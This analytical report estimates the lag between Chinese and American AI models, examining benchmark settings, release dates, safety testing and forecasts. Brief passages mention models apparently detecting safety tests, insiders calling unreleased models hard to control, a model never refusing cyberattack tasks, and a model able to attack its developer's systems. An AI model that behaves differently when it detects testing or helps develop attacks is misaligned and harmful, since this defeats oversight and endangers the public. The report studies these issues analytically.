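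Some errors are easy to fix once found. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI traced many odd scores for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Since August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has compared providers against its own installation of the official weights, starting with GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

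### Precision, effort and budget

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each weight. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds the weights more coarsely. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seemed to offer users the 8-bit version. CAISI's check against Z.ai's published scores suggests the rounding did little harm, at least on question-answering tests. Rounding is hardly an issue for Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights.

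A tester who pays a host to run a model may not know what numerical precision the host uses. *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government website where people compare models, warns that some hosts may use 8 bits or fewer without saying so. Willison notes that even knowing the precision may not be enough to predict how well a hosted model performs.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works before it answers, affects closed models too. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that moving GPT-5.4 from standard to very high effort raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. If a tester ran a Chinese model at maximum effort and an American one at a standard setting, the estimated lag would be too short. CAISI avoided this in May by using very high or maximum effort for every model in its table.

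Models tested at the same settings can use different numbers of tokens. At maximum effort, K3 typically used many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests, according to thezvi. A token limit could therefore stop K3 before it finishes tasks it would otherwise solve.

For agents, CAISI limits a weighted sum of tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

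Suppose an agent writes 150,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones. The software resends the history at every step, so its total input is 10 million. The 500,000 tokens count as 115,000 and the 10 million as 200,000, which brings the sum to 465,000, within the 500,000 limit that CAISI sets for SWE-bench Verified. A model that wrote 200,000 tokens for the same task would reach 515,000 and exceed the limit. The limit is fair for comparing what models can do with a given amount of text, but it can understate what a cheap, wordy model can do for a given amount of money.

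### Prompts and scaffolds

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged 97% on the three contests, nearly tying the best American models. Its scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt, which would have put its average at roughly 87% to 92%, clearly behind those models. CAISI doesn't give the same comparison for American models, which might also gain from a custom prompt.

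Prompts matter less on some other tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so one standard error is about three points and the whole range could be due to chance.

The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, has a larger effect. Switching it changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch says weaker models are especially sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Using the same scaffold for every model makes the comparison cleaner, though it may suit some models better than others. Testing each model with its developer's own scaffold shows more of what the model can do, but the scores then also reflect differences between the scaffolds.

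K3 seems less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than K2 Thinking. According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, with Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3% with a simple standard one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, K3 scored slightly higher with Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7%) than with Moonshot's scaffold (72.9%).

CAISI's standard scaffold could explain some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's deficit, but probably not most of it. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond by more than twice the largest scaffold effect that Epoch found.

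The interface between scaffold and model can matter as much. Epoch reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, measured a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. OpenAI found that using its newer interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. Some models also need their earlier reasoning passed back to them at every step. Moonshot says that K3 does, and CAISI preserved the reasoning of both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

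Even a tester who does all this correctly may not bring out an open model's full ability, and AISI acknowledges this limit in its own cyber tests. Users can also train an open model further. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these further-trained versions repeatedly match or beat the official release, but the advantage shrinks as models get larger, so it is probably small for a model the size of K3.

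### Closed models and their safeguards

*compar:IA* notes that testers can't rule out extra processing, hidden tools or routing between models when they query a closed model through its company's service. They may therefore be comparing an American model that has this extra help with a Chinese model running alone, which would lengthen the measured lag. The French website the paper describes also ran open models without system prompts at first, while closed models usually came with default instructions, so the open models may have received fewer votes.

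Safeguards have the opposite effect when they stay on. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and can also add filters that block requests or hand them to another model (a fallback). Moonshot's model card shows how often this happened when the company tested American models.

| Test | Model | Blocked or handed over | Score | Kimi K3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Fable 5 | 35% of tasks | 35.0 | 42.0 |
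| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 14 of 80 tasks | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 80 tasks | 64.8 | 72.9 |

If the ten refusals were counted as failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, its score without refusals would have been 64.8 ÷ 0.875, or 74.1. Kimi K3 would then trail by about a point instead of leading by eight. Fable 5's score on SWE-Marathon is harder to correct, because the model that took over may have solved some of the tasks. On the public leaderboard Agents' Last Exam, where K3 also beat Fable 5, 40% of Fable 5's tasks are labeled "downgraded".

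In July, CAISI removed much of this problem by testing Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, though the refusals trained into the models remained. UK AISI and CAISI also turned off the system-level safeguards of the American models they compared with K3. The resulting scores are closer to what American companies have built, and are the right scores for comparing the two countries' technical ability. But the public can't use everything the American models can do, so the practical gap may be smaller for someone seeking help with a cyberattack. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved developing attacks.

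Turning off these safeguards probably affects the score gap more than the backward-looking lag, because CAISI matched GLM-5.2 overall with GPT-5.2, which isn't among the three models it lists as tested with safeguards off. A trend-line lag is more sensitive to this change than the backward-looking lag, because the newest models help set the slope of the American line.

### Developers' scores and missing tests

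According to Amin, the first scores for a new model mostly come from its developer, and independent checks follow weeks to months later. An estimate made on release day may therefore compare a Chinese developer's own results with independent results for older American models. SPAR found that developers' scores run five points high in both countries, but the inflation would not cancel out in this comparison because only the Chinese score would include it.

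Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own and found that most agreed closely, so reported scores aren't always inflated. But GPQA is simple to run because it is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, while agent tests leave the tester far more decisions about how to run them.

Moonshot's table for K3 mixes scores from several sources. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot ran K3 itself but took GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai, the Claude scores from Artificial Analysis and the GPT scores from OpenAI. It used the best score it could find for each rival, so the mixture doesn't necessarily favour K3. For SWE-Marathon, it adapted some tasks to Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, so its results may not match the official ones.

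The same table is missing scores for GLM-5.2 on 17 of its 45 benchmarks and for Fable 5 on four. CAISI had no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro in July. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their security tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it at the time.

Epoch AI runs only 13 of the 59 benchmarks now in its index and takes the rest from outside leaderboards, so whether a Chinese model has a score often depends on other people's budgets and access. A missing score doesn't bias the model's overall score if the model would have done as well on that test as on the others. But suppose a Chinese model performs at a level of 150 on public tests and 145 on private ones. With equal influence for both kinds, it should score 147.5, but it scores 150 if nobody runs the private tests. At 14 points a year, the extra 2.5 points shorten the estimated lag by about two months.

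### Size of each effect on the lag

The next table converts some of these effects into months. It uses the eight-benchmark average from CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. American models gained about two points a month on that average if V4 Pro matches GPT-5. The estimates are rough, and most are based on one or two measurements.

| Testing condition | Measured Chinese lag | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
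| Mathematics tests without the developer's prompt | Longer | Three to six weeks, from GLM-5.2's loss of 5% to 10% |
| Scaffold that suits only the American model | Longer | Up to a month, from 15 points on SWE-bench Verified |
| Faulty host | Longer | Three months, if it costs 6.3 points on every test |
| Token limit that stops a wordy Chinese model | Longer | Unknown |
| No special effort to improve an open model | Longer | Slight, in AISI's judgement |
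| Hidden processing in a closed service | Longer | Unknown |
| American safeguards off | Longer than for public versions | Unknown |
| American safeguards on | Shorter | Unknown in months; about nine points for GPT-5.6 Sol on Moonshot's coding test |
| Higher reasoning effort for the Chinese model only | Shorter | Unknown |
| Developer's scores for the Chinese model only | Shorter | Two and a half months, if they are five points too high |
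| No private tests for the Chinese model | Shorter | Two months in the invented example |

CAISI and AISI give open models standard treatment, and CAISI removes some restrictions on closed ones. These choices alone would make their estimates of the lag more likely to be too long than too short. Estimates based on a Chinese developer's launch results are more likely to be too short.

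## Release dates and unreleased models

Two people who agree on every model's score can still disagree about the lag if they date the models differently. A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before outsiders hear of it. The developer can then announce the model, give selected customers access, open it to the public and publish its weights on different days.

### Five possible dates

A dash in this table means that a step has not happened or that its date is not public.

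| Model | Internal use | Announcement | Limited access | Public release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 20 December 2024 | – | 16 April 2025 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 9 June 2026 | – | 9 June 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 16 July 2026 | – | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

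The right date depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone who defends software against attackers needs to know when the weights came out. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. K3 therefore trails GPT-5.4 Pro by 4.4 months if measured by its announcement and 4.7 months if measured by the release of its weights. A company choosing a product needs the public release dates. Someone comparing the two countries' laboratories would want to know when the models were used internally, which developers rarely disclose.

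Estimators sometimes mix limited and general release dates. scaling01 dated Mythos Preview by its limited release but GPT-5.6 Sol by its general release. OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies 13 days before the general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The inconsistency did not affect K3's lag on Epoch's index, because K3 scored well below both models.

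Developers can also withdraw a model. Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic shut it off for all customers to comply with a government order barring foreign nationals from using it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned on 1 July. A frontier defined as the highest score so far still includes Fable 5 during this period. But customers could not use Fable 5 when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the gap between the models available to them was smaller than the gap on the index.

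### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI released o3 117 days after announcing it. Epoch AI lists both dates but describes o3 as an April 2025 release. Counting from the announcement instead of the release adds 3.8 months to any estimate of how far a model trails o3.

Under Epoch's one-point rule and original scores, dating o3 by its announcement instead of its release lengthens the Chinese lag for much of 2025. When Alibaba released its open Qwen3 on 25 July, the lag was 3.3 months from o3's release and 7.1 months from its announcement. By 31 December, the lags had grown to 8.5 and 12.4 months. Dating the Chinese models by announcement as well would not change these results.

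The release date is the safer choice for o3 because it matches the version that Epoch scored, whose identifier contains the date 16 April 2025. The announcement date has some appeal for comparing laboratories, since OpenAI had some version of o3 in December 2024. But OpenAI then had almost four months to change the model, so the December version may have scored higher or lower.

Once a Chinese model matches an American one, the American model's date no longer affects the estimated lag. DeepSeek-V3.2 counts as matching o3 on Epoch's September 2026 scores, so o3's date no longer affects the lag for 31 December 2025.

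Other models in Epoch's table also have two dates, which are 51 days apart for xAI's Grok 3 and 19 days apart for Qwen3-Max. Neither difference affects the year-end lag, because Grok 3 scored below o1, which was already out, and the open Qwen3 had already scored almost as high as Qwen3-Max.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February. Staff had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It decided against a general release because the model could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

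The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, with stricter safeguards on Fable 5. In its launch announcement, Anthropic told users to expect Mythos 5 to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Depending on the date chosen, the United States therefore reached this level in February, April or June, a range of 105 days.

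The choice among the three dates doesn't change the backward-looking lag for a much weaker Chinese model. The count for Qwen3.7-Max, for example, starts with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, before all three.

Including Mythos Preview does change the score gap. Epoch had no score for the model, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161 (90% interval 158 to 166). Fable 5 had 160 at the time, and has 162.5 on Epoch's September scale. If Mythos Preview would also score about 162.5 on that scale, including it raises the American frontier on 7 April by almost four points, from GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6, and widens the gap to every Chinese model by the same amount. Without Mythos Preview, the frontier would stay at 158.6 until GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April.

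Including Mythos Preview changes forecasts because it gives Chinese models a higher target at an earlier date and makes the American trend steeper. By scaling01's calculation, Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview and by 18.1 without it. The forward-looking lag, meaning the time until China is forecast to match the model, also depends on the starting date. It is six weeks longer when counted from the first internal use than from 7 April, and nine weeks shorter when counted from the launch of Fable 5.

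Kimi K3 is just strong enough for the February date to affect its backward-looking lag. That lag is normally counted from 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro came out. If Mythos Preview had already passed K3's level on 24 February, the count would start nine days earlier, and the lag at K3's announcement would be 4.7 months instead of 4.4. But this compares an internal date for one American model with a public date for another, and OpenAI's staff had presumably used GPT-5.4 Pro before 5 March. scaling01 chose 7 April partly because outsiders don't know when other models were available internally. It's also unclear whether the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later tested.

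The effect is larger for a stronger model. Suppose a Chinese model released on 9 October 2026 fell clearly short of Fable 5 and Mythos Preview but beat every other American model released before Fable 5. Its lag would be four months if measured from Fable 5's public release, six from Mythos Preview's limited release and seven and a half from the first internal use.

Computer security is a special case because Fable 5's filters block offensive cyber tasks, so its launch didn't give the public access to Mythos Preview's attack skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which seems to have reached a similar level in August, may have been the first model at that level that anyone could run without the developer's filters. A Chinese laboratory can therefore trail by several months in security and still be the first to give the public unrestricted access to these skills.

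### The lag between laboratories

The lag in public releases equals the lag between laboratories only if both countries' developers wait equally long before releasing a model. Otherwise:

lag between laboratories = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

A model's release delay is the time from its first internal use to its public release. K3's interpolated public lag was 4.9 months. If the American models at K3's level had release delays of three months and K3 had a delay of one month, the lag between laboratories would be 6.9 months. If those delays were reversed, the lag would be 2.9 months. These delays are hypothetical because OpenAI and Moonshot have not published the real ones.

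The American delay in this formula applies to the older models that the Chinese model matches, not to the models that American developers are holding back now. In July, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding their best models because of legal uncertainty about releases, and that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had presumably finished training. Both were public by September, and the strongest GPT-6 model scored 166. If that model was complete in July, the score gap between laboratories was nearly nine points when Moonshot announced K3, rather than the five points between K3 and Fable 5.

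There is some evidence that American companies have waited many months to release models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Counting from the end of GPT-4's pretraining would increase the lag between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 from 14 months to 21. That would overstate the gap between the laboratories, because GPT-4 still needed further training and DeepSeek-V2 had also finished pretraining before its release. Buck and Anders also report that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when the project was called Q*, but the system may have been much weaker then.

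Buck and Anders think that competition has since forced companies to release models fairly soon after testing them. They expect delays to grow again if one company gets so far ahead that it can compete without releasing its best model. They also estimate that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. That figure covers all information useful for AI safety, including training methods and company politics, so it shouldn't be added to the lag as if it were the American release delay.

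By late 2026, American developers were again holding back very strong models. TMTPost's *AI“奥本海默”时刻*, a Chinese commentary on AI's "Oppenheimer moment", cites interviews with more than 20 insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic, who described their companies' unreleased models as hard or even impossible to control. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is strong evidence of how capable Anthropic's internal model was, but to convert that into a number of months, we would need to know when the company first had the model and when a public model will match it.

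Some of these models may never come out. If American developers stopped releasing models above a certain level and Chinese developers did not, the best public Chinese model would eventually match the best public American one, and the public lag would be zero even if American laboratories were still a year ahead. Researchers could include unreleased models to avoid this, but they would have to rely on developers' published scores, which outsiders couldn't check.

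### Time spent on safety testing

If American developers test their models longer before release than Chinese developers do, release dates understate the lag between laboratories. scaling01 thinks more thorough American safety testing "could add another month", but gives no calculation.

The best available evidence concerns outside evaluators' access times. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these times, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results.

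| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these periods are much shorter than a month, and not all of that time delays the release, because evaluators often test an early version while the developer is still working on the model. For Opus 4.6, the evaluation group Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic kept to its release schedule and released the model without one.

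Developers' own safety work can take longer. Anthropic spent the "past few months" before Fable 5's launch improving its safeguards, and Fable 5 launched nine weeks after the limited release of Mythos Preview. Some of those nine weeks may not have been a safety delay, since Fable 5 is a different model and Anthropic may still have been training it. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards, then released the model first as a limited preview at the US government's request. CAISI ran more tests during that preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

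The government may make such delays routine. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release, as Fortune (2026) reports. If American developers waited the full 30 days and Chinese developers had no equivalent delay, scaling01's extra month would be about right for new models. The order can't have delayed GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4 Pro, the models on either side of K3, because both were already public.

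### Chinese release delays

Chinese developers must also pass content security assessments before a public launch, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, but it is unclear how long these delay a model. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* recounts a conversation in which the writer heard that the regulator was fairly hands-off for the time being. That is hearsay, and miclchen lists no Chinese developers, so the claim that American testing takes longer is plausible but unproven.

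Delays in releasing Chinese models may be growing. In July 2026, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). But Webster (2026) pointed out in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that open releases had continued.

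In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global (2026)* cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television as saying that the controls would not cover overseas access through websites, apps and APIs. Under such controls, foreign customers might be able to use a Chinese model well before they could download it.

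By December, MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying the publication of their weights, according to an article in the state-run Global Times, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax also restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. In its own tests, MiniMax found that M4 could break modern encryption schemes and chain software flaws to attack the company's systems. Foreign testers with only the public version could therefore underestimate what MiniMax has built and overestimate how far it trails American laboratories.

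## Forecasting when Chinese models will reach today's American level

In July 2026, scaling01 forecast that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. In the same post, scaling01 used the fitted trend lines to estimate a backward-looking lag of about six months. The forward-looking lag of eleven months is longer because it depends on how fast Chinese models will improve, while the backward-looking lag depends on how fast American models improved.

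### Extending the Chinese line

To make the forecast, scaling01 fitted a straight line to the Chinese record-setters on the Epoch Capabilities Index and extended it until it reached 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview:

date of match = today + (target score − Chinese line today) ÷ Chinese rise per year

Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was on the Chinese line, so the line had to rise 5.5 points between 16 July and 7 March, or about 8.5 points a year.

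The forecast's uncertainty range runs from 28 December 2026, when the upper edge of the 90% band around the line reaches 161, to 18 June 2027, when the lower edge does. scaling01 also extended separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai.

| Line | Rise per year | Reaches 161 | Forward-looking lag | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 8.5 points (implied) | 7 March 2027 | 11 months | 8.7–14.4 months |
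| Moonshot | 13.8 points | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1–10.6 months |
| Z.ai | 16.2 points | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6–12.5 months |

The two companies' lines are steeper than the national one because both were well behind the best Chinese models in mid-2025 and have caught up since. Extending their lines assumes that they will now advance the Chinese frontier at the same speed. scaling01 concedes that picking the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories may bias the result.

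The ranges are also too narrow. They use a fixed target of 161, but scaling01's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 158 to 166. At 8.5 points a year, the Chinese line would reach 158 at the end of October 2026 and 166 in October 2027. The national band also covers only uncertainty in the line's position, and individual models can score above or below the line. Epoch AI includes that scatter when it extends the American trend, and its 90% range for 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176, a width equal to nearly nine months of American progress.

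### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The commenter StanislavKrym gives its ECI as 162 in a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*.

That score can't be compared directly with the target of 161, because Epoch had refitted the index since July. The refit raised Claude Fable 5 from 160 to 162.5, and Mythos Preview would probably now score between 162.5 and 163.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore came within about a point and a half of Mythos Preview, and perhaps much closer, six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced. The national forecast had given the end of December as the earliest plausible date for a match.

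The new model also scored above both trend lines fitted earlier to Epoch's September scores. Extended to 23 October, the line starting with DeepSeek-R1 reaches 155.8 and the line starting with DeepSeek-V2 reaches 158.9. Some of the difference may come from rescaling, because Epoch changed its statistical method in November. But Kimi K3 was already above both lines, and a second Moonshot model even further above them makes a faster Chinese trend more likely.

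The next table updates the forecast by starting from Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 162. One target is 166, the score of GPT-6 Astra, which was public by September. The other is 168.8, the American frontier's level in early December according to Epoch's trend.

| Assumed Chinese pace | Points per year | Reaches 166 | Reaches 168.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17.4 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
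| scaling01's line for Moonshot | 13.8 | February 2027 | April 2027 |
| Line from DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3.7-Max | 9.5 | March 2027 | July 2027 |
| Half of Moonshot's pace | 6.9 | May 2027 | October 2027 |

A Chinese model would reach the level American models had reached in early December in three to eleven months. These dates are too early if Kimi K3.1 Pro was a lucky outlier, because the forecast starts from that model's performance rather than from a trend line through its predecessors.

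### Speed-ups and jumps

If both countries gain 12 points a year and the Chinese frontier is 6 points lower, both lags are six months. The hypothetical cases below start from that position and assume that China keeps the pace shown after each change.

| Case | American score | Chinese score | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 12 points a year | 150 | 144 | 6 months | 6 months |
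| An American model jumps 6 points above the trend | 156 | 144 | 6 months | 12 months |
| American pace doubles to 24 for a year, China stays at 12 | 174 | 156 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Chinese pace rises to 18 for six months, the United States stays at 12 | 156 | 153 | 3 months | 2 months |

The jump doubles the forward-looking lag and leaves the other lag unchanged. Mythos Preview was such a jump. If the American trend was rising by 14 points a year, Mythos Preview was about 2.3 points above it in April. At the Chinese pace that scaling01 assumed, those 2.3 points alone add roughly three months to the forecast.

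Jumps can also make the backward-looking lag depend heavily on the matching rule. StanislavKrym counts GPT-5.5 Pro as the first model to exceed 162, on 23 April, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind at release. That lag had grown to 7.4 months by 5 December. But the best American score rose by less than a point between GPT-5.5 Pro and the end of August, then jumped to 166. Epoch's rule treats scores within a point as equal, so with the September scores it would measure the lag from the first American model above 163. No American model released by mid-August had scored that high, so the release-day lag would be at most 2.3 months.

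### Convergence and divergence

When both trends are straight, the backward-looking lag changes at a constant rate:

change in lag, in months per year = 12 × (1 − Chinese slope ÷ American slope)

The lag stays constant if the two slopes are equal, and grows by three months every year if the Chinese slope is three quarters of the American one. The next table applies the formula to scaling01's July slopes, in points per year.

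| Chinese slope | Against OpenAI (14.3) | Against Anthropic without Mythos Preview (18.1) | Against Anthropic with it (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National (8.5) | +4.9 months | +6.4 months | +7.9 months |
| Moonshot (13.8) | +0.4 months | +2.9 months | +5.4 months |
| Z.ai (16.2) | −1.6 months | +1.3 months | +4.2 months |

Z.ai was the only Chinese developer gaining on an American one, and it was gaining only on OpenAI. If Chinese models kept improving at the 17.4 points a year they have gained since December 2025, their lag would shrink by 2.6 months a year against OpenAI's rate of improvement but still grow against Anthropic's faster one.

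These slopes can change. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both increases came from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If so, Anthropic scaled it up later than OpenAI, and Chinese developers might get a similar one-off acceleration from it. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be an early sign of this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had far more reinforcement learning.

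On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's lines put Chinese models ahead of American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot ahead of Anthropic as early as February 2027. On the ECI, the lines never cross. The choice of tests explains this difference better than the Artificial Analysis index's ceiling of 100, which slows whoever is ahead. In July that index leaned towards agent and coding tasks, where Chinese developers had improved fastest. When scaling01 removed most of the ceiling's effect with a logit transform, Moonshot and Z.ai still reached higher peak speeds.

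For a while the index seemed to support the forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), compared with 44 for Kimi K3 and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). It also ranked above GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Days later, version 5 replaced the tests, and the gap grew from 3 points to 12. Nobody will be able to check the forecast of a late-2027 crossing, because it was about a version of the index that no longer exists. The ECI forecast is easier to check because Epoch can rescore old and new models together, although the target score changes each time.

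The newsletter TheWhiteBox reports that Alibaba's head of Qwen development gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

### Chips and release cycles

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts*. Some Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China.

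Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely.

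How much that would lengthen the lag depends on how much each release improves. Suppose Moonshot were China's only developer and each of its models came out 5 months behind. With a release every 6 months, the lag would climb from 5 months to 11 between releases and average 8. With a release every 12 months, it would climb from 5 to 17 and average 11. The 12-month figures assume that each model improves twice as much as before, to make up for the longer wait. If each improves only as much as before, Moonshot's pace halves, as in the last row of the forecast table, and the lag keeps growing from one release to the next.

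The national effect should be smaller if only Moonshot is affected, because Alibaba and DeepSeek both had models within about two points of Kimi K3 in August. But the rule applies to any Chinese company that rents chips abroad. Gradient Flow argues that chip shortages do lasting damage because they slow the cycle of training, testing and correcting that produces much of a model's improvement. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the rule took effect, so its score doesn't show the rule's effect.

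### How much distillation contributes

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could explain how Chinese companies with so little computing power stay within months of the frontier. It could also make their progress fragile, because American companies might manage to block it.

scaling01 looked for signs of it in the speed of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power and data. That is when large-scale distillation might have begun. scaling01 doesn't think much of this as an estimate, and lists other explanations: following is easier than leading, the index's tests are public and easy to train for, and the window may just have been a lucky one. The post settles on a mixture of all of these, with distillation contributing some unknown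 amount above zero.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that distillation contributes less. In its account, developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chinese experts could write the starting data instead, but companies distil because it is much cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

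Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this account fairly well, since Moonshot gained almost five points on the ECI in three months without a new base model. But that doesn't rule out help from American models. Kimi K3's base model may already have been trained on distilled data. A developer can also use an American model to grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning, which scaling01 would count as distillation too.

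Gradient Flow argues the opposite, that reliance on distillation limits how capable Chinese models can become. It also sees a large American lead in coding agents that isn't shrinking. The October results are mixed on that point, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trailed badly on FrontierCode 2.0.

Nobody has measured the contribution directly. In *America First*, mtslive admits that the evidence linking Chinese progress to American progress is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and adds that American laboratories have adopted several techniques that Chinese laboratories pioneered.

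### If American developers slowed down

In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer asked how the gap would change if American companies slowed down without a deal with China. Besides distillation and smuggled chips, they count four American contributions to Chinese progress: purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the help Chinese researchers get from American models.

A simple model shows why the size of these contributions matters. Suppose both countries gain 14 points a year and the United States leads by seven points, or six months. Suppose also that the American-derived part of Chinese progress slows in step with American progress. China would then catch up after the following times.

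| American-derived share of Chinese progress | United States halves its pace | United States stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | 24 months | 12 months |
| All | Never | Never |

Every row is consistent with the same six-month lag, so tilmanr and Schaeffer are right that today's figure alone isn't enough to answer the question.

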